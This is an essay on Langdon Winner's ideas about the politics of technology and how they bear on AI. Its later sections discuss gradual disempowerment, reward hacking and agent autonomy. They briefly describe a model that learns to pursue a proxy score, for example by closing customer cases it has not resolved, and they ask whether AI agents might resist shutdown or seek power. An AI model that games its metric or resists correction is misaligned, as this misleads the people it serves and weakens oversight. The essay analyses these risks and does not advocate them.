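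A second example is Cyrus McCormick's reaper factory in Chicago, which installed new moulding machines in the mid-1880s at an estimated cost of $500,000. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost than before, but unskilled workers could run them, and McCormick was fighting a union of skilled moulders. The company abandoned the machines after three years, by which time it had destroyed the union.

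A design can exclude or harm people without anyone intending it. In the 1970s disabled Americans pointed out that ordinary buses, buildings and sidewalks shut them out of public life, mostly because designers had never thought about them. Winner's most detailed case is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It cut the cost of harvesting by about five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while output rose substantially. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. The researchers also bred tougher, less tasty tomatoes that could survive the machine.

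William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, concluded that the developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry. The Daedalus essay attributes the outcome to a long-standing pattern of agricultural research favouring big business. Winner did not compare tomatoes with crops still picked by hand, so his figures cannot show how many of the growers would have gone out of business anyway.

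**Some technologies require or favour a certain kind of authority.** This claim is stronger, because changing the design would make no significant difference. Winner's clearest example is the atom bomb, which he argued is so lethal that it needs a centralised and rigid chain of command under any government. Other technologies, he wrote, are only "strongly compatible" with certain political relationships. Supporters of solar power, for example, said that it suited a democracy because local people could run it, but they did not claim that it required one.

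Winner also distinguished authority inside a technical system from the system's effects on the rest of society. A democracy can try to keep the military discipline around its nuclear bombs from spreading into civilian life. He was less hopeful about reactors that ran on plutonium, because the risk of terrorists stealing the fuel might lead the government to subject workers and ordinary citizens to background checks, wiretapping and informers. He admitted that nothing is "required" in an absolute sense. Even the bomb needs strict command only because people want to prevent its unauthorised use, although hardly anyone would give up that aim.

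Both claims bear on AI. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) starts from Winner's essay and examines inputs that people design to make an AI system fail, such as patterned glasses that stop a camera from recognising the wearer. Engineers usually treat vulnerability to these inputs as a security fault. On Winner's first claim, fixing the fault may also settle a dispute. A face-recognition system that nobody can fool stops impostors, but it also stops protesters from hiding from the police.

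The second claim fits face recognition less well. A phone that unlocks for its owner needs only a record of one face, so the technology does not require a central authority. Identifying strangers in a crowd is strongly compatible with central control, because it takes many cameras and a large database, which the police or a big company can most easily provide. But it still leaves much more room for choice than the bomb does, since a legislature could forbid it or limit the database, and engineers could design the system to delete what it records.

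### The social constructivists

In the 1980s a group of sociologists approached technology from the other direction, by asking how social groups shape it. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, proposed studying technology the way sociologists had begun to study science. Social constructivists hold that groups see different problems in the same device, and that its design becomes stable when they agree on it. Early high-wheeled bicycles, for instance, thrilled athletic young men but were dangerous to many other people, and the modern bicycle came out of attempts to satisfy both groups.

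Winner attacked this programme in a 1993 article, "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty". He complained that constructivists explained where technologies came from but largely ignored their effects on people. He also objected to their picture of society as a collection of groups. According to *The Social Construction of Technology*, he considered this picture essentially pluralist, and other critics agreed that it hid the background conditions that make some groups more powerful than others. For example, a researcher who studied only the groups that helped design the tomato harvester could leave out the farmworkers, who lost the most.

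Pinch later acknowledged some of this criticism and joined in it. Winner also charged that constructivists avoided judging whether a technology was good or bad. Aibar responded in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology* (1996) by defending the value of their research for such judgments. The two approaches can also be combined. Brey noted in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* that some philosophers, such as Andrew Feenberg, were bringing constructivist ideas into their own work. Winner had allowed for this in 1980, when he called his approach a necessary complement to social explanations of technology, not a replacement for them.

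The harder disagreement was about effects. Steve Woolgar, a constructivist sociologist, argued in 1991 that a technology's effects are as open to interpretation as its origins, and that Winner had simply declared what effect Moses's bridges had.

### The dispute over the bridges

Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, found that the bridge story in Caro's biography rested on two interviews. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, said Moses had told him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, had measured a bridge, found eleven feet of clearance at the curb where he expected fourteen, and inferred the motive. Koppelman told Caro about this almost half a century after Moses began the parkways.

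There were more ordinary explanations for the low bridges. Parkways across the United States were closed to buses and trucks anyway, with apparently one exception near Washington, and higher bridges would have cost much more. People could also reach the Long Island beaches by other roads. Domus' *Bruno Latour* (2022) adds that Moses's plans explicitly excluded trucks, and dismisses the racial motive as "pure ideology". But Joerges still called Moses an "undemocratic scoundrel". Moses had vetoed a railway branch to Jones Beach, which Caro took as further evidence of prejudice.

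Winner told Joerges in a 1994 interview that his point was "not explanatory, it is about political choices". This is a weak defence, because anyone choosing between two designs needs to know what each will do.

Woolgar and Cooper (1999), in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, replied to Joerges in the same issue. They printed a bus timetable and said they had thought of publishing it alone as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published". Yet they denied that anyone could settle the matter, called the story an urban legend, and argued that all artifacts are ambivalent, so that technology both does and does not have politics. Joerges (1999), in *Scams Cannot be Busted*, answered that his case never depended on Moses's intentions, and that he had deliberately chosen historians who were revising Moses's reputation. He expected people to cite the story less in future. In 2020, *Politics of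 Adversarial Machine Learning* repeated the story and cited Woolgar and Cooper in support.

The evidence does not settle Moses's motive. Shapiro's testimony is direct, but it came late and from one man. The ban on buses is enough to explain why there were none on the parkways. The height of the bridges is still relevant, because officials can lift a ban in a day, while raising two hundred bridges would take years. The bridges could therefore keep tall buses out long after anyone wanted them to, although this would matter less if buses could reach the beach by other roads.

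If the bridge story is false, Winner loses his best-known evidence that a designer's prejudice can persist in a structure. Joerges thought the bridges were the only immediately plausible case of a political aim built into a design. The McCormick machines come close, but their owner chose to buy them and did not design them. Winner's claim that a design can harm people without anyone intending it is unaffected, because it rests on the tomato harvester and the exclusion of disabled people. His arguments about the bomb and plutonium don't depend on the bridges either.

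Joerges also made a more general objection, which would weaken Winner's first claim even if the bridge story were true. He argued that the power of a built thing lies in who has the right to use it, and that its form constrains people "only rarely and in the most trivial senses". Rights explain a great deal, including why buses were absent from the parkways. But a person in a wheelchair may have the right to enter a building and still be unable to get up the steps.

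## Winner's ideas in arguments about AI, up to December 2026

Several recent writers on AI cite Winner, some for the 1977 book and others for the 1980 essay on the politics of artifacts. Only some are concerned with people losing control. The paper that introduced the idea of gradual disempowerment does not cite him, although its argument is close to his.

### Who cites Winner

*On Bullshit Engines' Politics* (Williams, 2026), a chapter for a book on Winner's legacy, uses Winner's 1980 essay to argue that people build their values into AI whether or not they mean to. One of Williams's examples is Word2Vec, a 2010s program that represented words as points in a mathematical space. It placed "woman" near "secretary" and "nurse" and far from "president" and "doctor", because the text it learned from contained the same prejudices. Williams adds that neither AI nor its present forms are inevitable.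 His argument extends Winner's point that designs can harm people unintentionally, but it is not about loss of control.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) uses a different point from the same essay. An organisation representing farmworkers sued University of California officials for spending tax money on the tomato harvester, and people who thought technology was neutral dismissed such opponents as "antitechnology". The paper looks for a similar problem in the American "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024: industry may weaken regulation by influencing how legislators understand AI.

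In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) quotes the definition of reverse adaptation from Winner's 1977 book and applies it to AI users, who have to fit their aims to a system they did not design. Hila combines it with the philosopher Andy Clark's use of the same term for surroundings that exploit people's habits for someone else's benefit, as junk food does.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises theories of gradual disempowerment as technologically deterministic, and cites Winner's book to support a description of determinism as the view that technology develops "autonomously" and overpowers society. The citation is a little misleading, because Winner was examining that belief and preferred the word "drift" to "determinism".

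In *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary calls for a return to Winner. Zachary writes that academics describe technology as something society shapes, while Senator Bernie Sanders and almost every other influential American describe AI as an outside force that people must adapt to. He quotes an essay Winner wrote about 25 years ago that made the same complaint about an earlier generation of technology. Winner thought the social constructivists were good at reconstructing past choices but "distinctly impotent" on current ones. That essay and the 1977 passage on Minsky's unpredictable programs both predate today's AI systems, so neither shows what Winner would say about them.

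*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) does not cite Winner. It does cite a 2015 article by Allan Dafoe, which argued that economic and military competition limits what societies can do even when each person is free to ignore it for a while. The paper therefore belongs to the same debate about determinism as Winner's work, but the link between the two is only a resemblance.

### Drift and gradual disempowerment

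Kulveit and colleagues think economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because of deliberate action, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but mainly because these systems cannot run without people. Firms need workers, who spend their wages on things they want, and this spending guides what firms produce. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP stayed at around 60% for over a century. Governments likewise need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate.

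AI could end this dependence. If AI can do most work better or more cheaply, income will no longer go mainly to workers. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose to a faster rival that does not. People will also have less reason to learn skills they expect AI to take over, which makes the replacement more likely. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as happens in some states that depend on oil revenue.

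Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for weaker rules. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they come to depend on a government that no longer needs them. Even if no AI system disobeys anyone, people might eventually be unable to influence events or even afford basic necessities, and the loss could be permanent.

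Kulveit and colleagues' argument closely resembles Winner's idea of drift, since the outcome accumulates from many local decisions and nobody chooses it as a whole. But Winner saw technologies moving in several directions, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think competition pushes every institution the same way. The companies Winner described also manipulated their customers because they needed them. For example, a power company that advertises luxury appliances still depends on people to buy electricity. Kulveit and colleagues describe what happens once institutions no longer need people, so Winner's cases cannot be evidence for the most important step in their argument.

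Hila gives a more precise account of how sensible choices can add up to a bad result. Checking an AI system's answers takes effort, so each person may do better by trusting them. If most people do this, shared standards of knowledge decline, and no single person can restore them by checking answers. Hila models this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each person has a reason not to. In Hila's analysis, the decline is not inevitable, because communication and institutional rules can lead to a better outcome.

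In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) take the opposing view. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but spread at a speed that people and organisations could manage. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them and getting people to adopt those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories, for instance, took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work done in them. Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism and expect that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI systems. They accept, however, that AI could increase inequality and concentrate power.

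AI has advanced very quickly since they wrote, but this does not settle the disagreement, because their main claim is about adoption. A greater difficulty is that slow change is not necessarily controlled. The Skolts came to depend on snowmobiles within a few years and industrial societies came to depend on electricity over decades, and no one chose the whole result in either case. Slow adoption gives people time to notice a problem, but they still have to act on it.

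Jedlička objects that theories of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as resistance from workers. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on AI in 2023. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths because their institutions differ.

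Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by saying that a state with advanced AI might be able to predict and suppress unrest. But it could do so only late in the process, and people could resist much earlier. They also say that intervention is still possible, so the charge of determinism is too strong. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenues. However, they expect measures that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because countries and companies that reject them may gain an advantage.

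Winner's work makes one part of the argument more plausible, that serious harm can result without anyone planning it. It gives much less support to the idea that humanity as a whole will lose power. When the Skolts adopted the snowmobile, some herders lost their livelihoods and others did well. That precedent suggests AI would make some people much more powerful than others, which would call for different remedies than a loss of power by everyone.

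### Reverse adaptation and proxy goals

In reverse adaptation, people change what they want to suit the means they have. AI researchers worry about a problem that looks similar. Developers train a model by rewarding it for high scores, but the score is only a proxy for what they want, and the model may learn to pursue the score instead. This can be hard to notice because a high-scoring answer is often what the user wanted too.

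Winner's College Board example only partly resembles a model learning a proxy goal. In both cases, a measure meant to serve a purpose can replace it. But the teachers had wanted their students to write well before the tests gave them a reason to neglect writing, and they could say what was being lost. A model in training has no earlier human purpose to give up, and its developers may keep theirs throughout training while the model learns something else. Reverse adaptation is a change in people's ends, whereas a proxy goal is a failure to give a model those ends.

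The mistakes also need different corrections. If a school has begun to value the wrong thing, its staff need to discuss what education is for, but developers may agree completely about what they want when their model has learned the wrong thing, and still not know how to train a model to do it.

The two problems can occur together. Suppose a company uses AI to answer customers' complaints and trains it to close cases quickly. The model may learn to close cases it has not resolved. If the managers then judge the whole department by how many cases it closes, they have adapted their ends to what the system does well. Winner's theory explains the managers' behaviour but not the model's. Kulveit and colleagues quote a warning from the AI researcher Paul Christiano that covers both. He warns that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure", which could lead to a slow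 catastrophe.

### The imperative and the race to build AI

To train a large model, AI companies need chips, electricity and data centres that others have to supply. This is the technological imperative in Winner's sense. The race to build AI has a different cause, which is that companies and governments fear what will happen if someone else gets there first.

If only one company in the world could build advanced AI, it would still need as much electricity for each model, but it would have no rival to beat. An agreement between rivals could end a race without changing the technology's requirements. Winner's imperative therefore explains why AI needs so much equipment better than it explains why companies are in a hurry. Dafoe's argument about competition is a better explanation for the hurry.

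Warnings can contribute to a race too. Zachary's example in Technology and Society is the letter Albert Einstein signed in August 1939 to warn President Roosevelt that a new and extremely powerful type of bomb might be possible. The letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project, which aimed to build the bomb before Germany did. Germany, it turned out, never made a sustained effort. The Americans hurried because of what they believed about a rival, not because anything about uranium itself required it.

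Competition also limits what one country can achieve by holding back alone. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect human influence, the most powerful economies may be those where people have lost the most influence. They therefore think success depends on international coordination. Without it, a country could control its own use of AI and still have little control over the overall result, much as in Winner's account of drift. The molecular biologists who suspended some of their DNA research in the 1970s avoided this problem by acting as an international group.

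### Working without AI

A medical study came close to the disconnection Winner proposed, though as part of a trial and not as an experiment in epistemological Luddism. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Doctors then used the tool for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date.

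The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The doctors were experienced, so a lack of training is unlikely to explain the drop.

One possible explanation is that the doctors had become used to the tool and were paying less attention without it. But the study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods. It also measured only how the doctors performed without the AI. Doctors who rely on AI may still find more polyps with it than they ever found without it, in which case the dependence is worth accepting as long as the tool is available.

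The study supports Winner's belief that disconnection can reveal changes people would otherwise miss, since the doctors could hardly have discovered a six-point fall by reflecting on their own work. It also improves on his method in one respect, because the researchers had a record from before the technology arrived, while Winner's volunteers would have had only their memories. But the doctors may have missed adenomas that they would have found a few months before, so learning about dependence in this way may harm people other than those who have become dependent.

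### Responsibility for AI agents

In the large organisations Winner described, each person could say that someone else had made the decision. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using software or other tools, could give people another excuse. Kulveit and colleagues note that people can question human officials and hold them accountable, but cannot put an AI agent on trial. The people who set an agent to work are still responsible for any damage it does, but they may find it easier to avoid answering for it because they can blame the agent.

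### Institutions and AI agents

The most important difference between Winner's subject and AI is who acts. Winner rejected the idea that there is "no one at the wheel" and that "the car literally drives itself". He described institutional autonomy, in which people run the systems even when nobody has chosen the overall result. His theory was not about machine autonomy, in which an AI agent can choose its own actions in pursuit of a task, sometimes without a person approving each step.

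We cannot infer from Winner's cases that AI agents will resist correction or seek power. NASA looked for new missions after the Moon landings because people wanted to keep a large organisation together, which is not evidence of whether a trained model would try to avoid being shut down. That evidence has to come from studies of AI systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed this evidence and found only weak plausibility for most components of loss of control. It concluded that governments need better measurements and cannot rely on probability estimates alone, not that they can ignore the risk.

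No one can use Winner to show that AI is safe, either. He could answer Kateb that he had never claimed machines had wills of their own, and this was a good answer in 1977. But an AI agent does not need a will, or any inner experience, to take a harmful action that nobody told it to take. Melman's claim that people can be captives "only of other men" is also weaker now. People still decide to build and release these systems and are responsible for those decisions, but they may not have decided on the particular action that does the damage.

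Machine autonomy makes some of Winner's other worries more serious. In 1914 the Kaiser could not judge whether Moltke was right about the trains, but General von Staab understood the railways and later disputed Moltke's claim. If AI agents draw up a plan too complicated for people to follow, and other agents check it, there may be no person who, like Staab, knows enough to challenge it. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about government, where reviewing an AI system's decisions may require still more AI.

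People also lose a way of stopping the system. Savio told students to put their bodies on the gears, and strikes, resignations and refusals to obey work because an organisation needs the people who run it. Every system in Winner's book had this weakness, however large. An organisation that replaces its staff with AI agents would have fewer people who could refuse, and it might keep running if they did.
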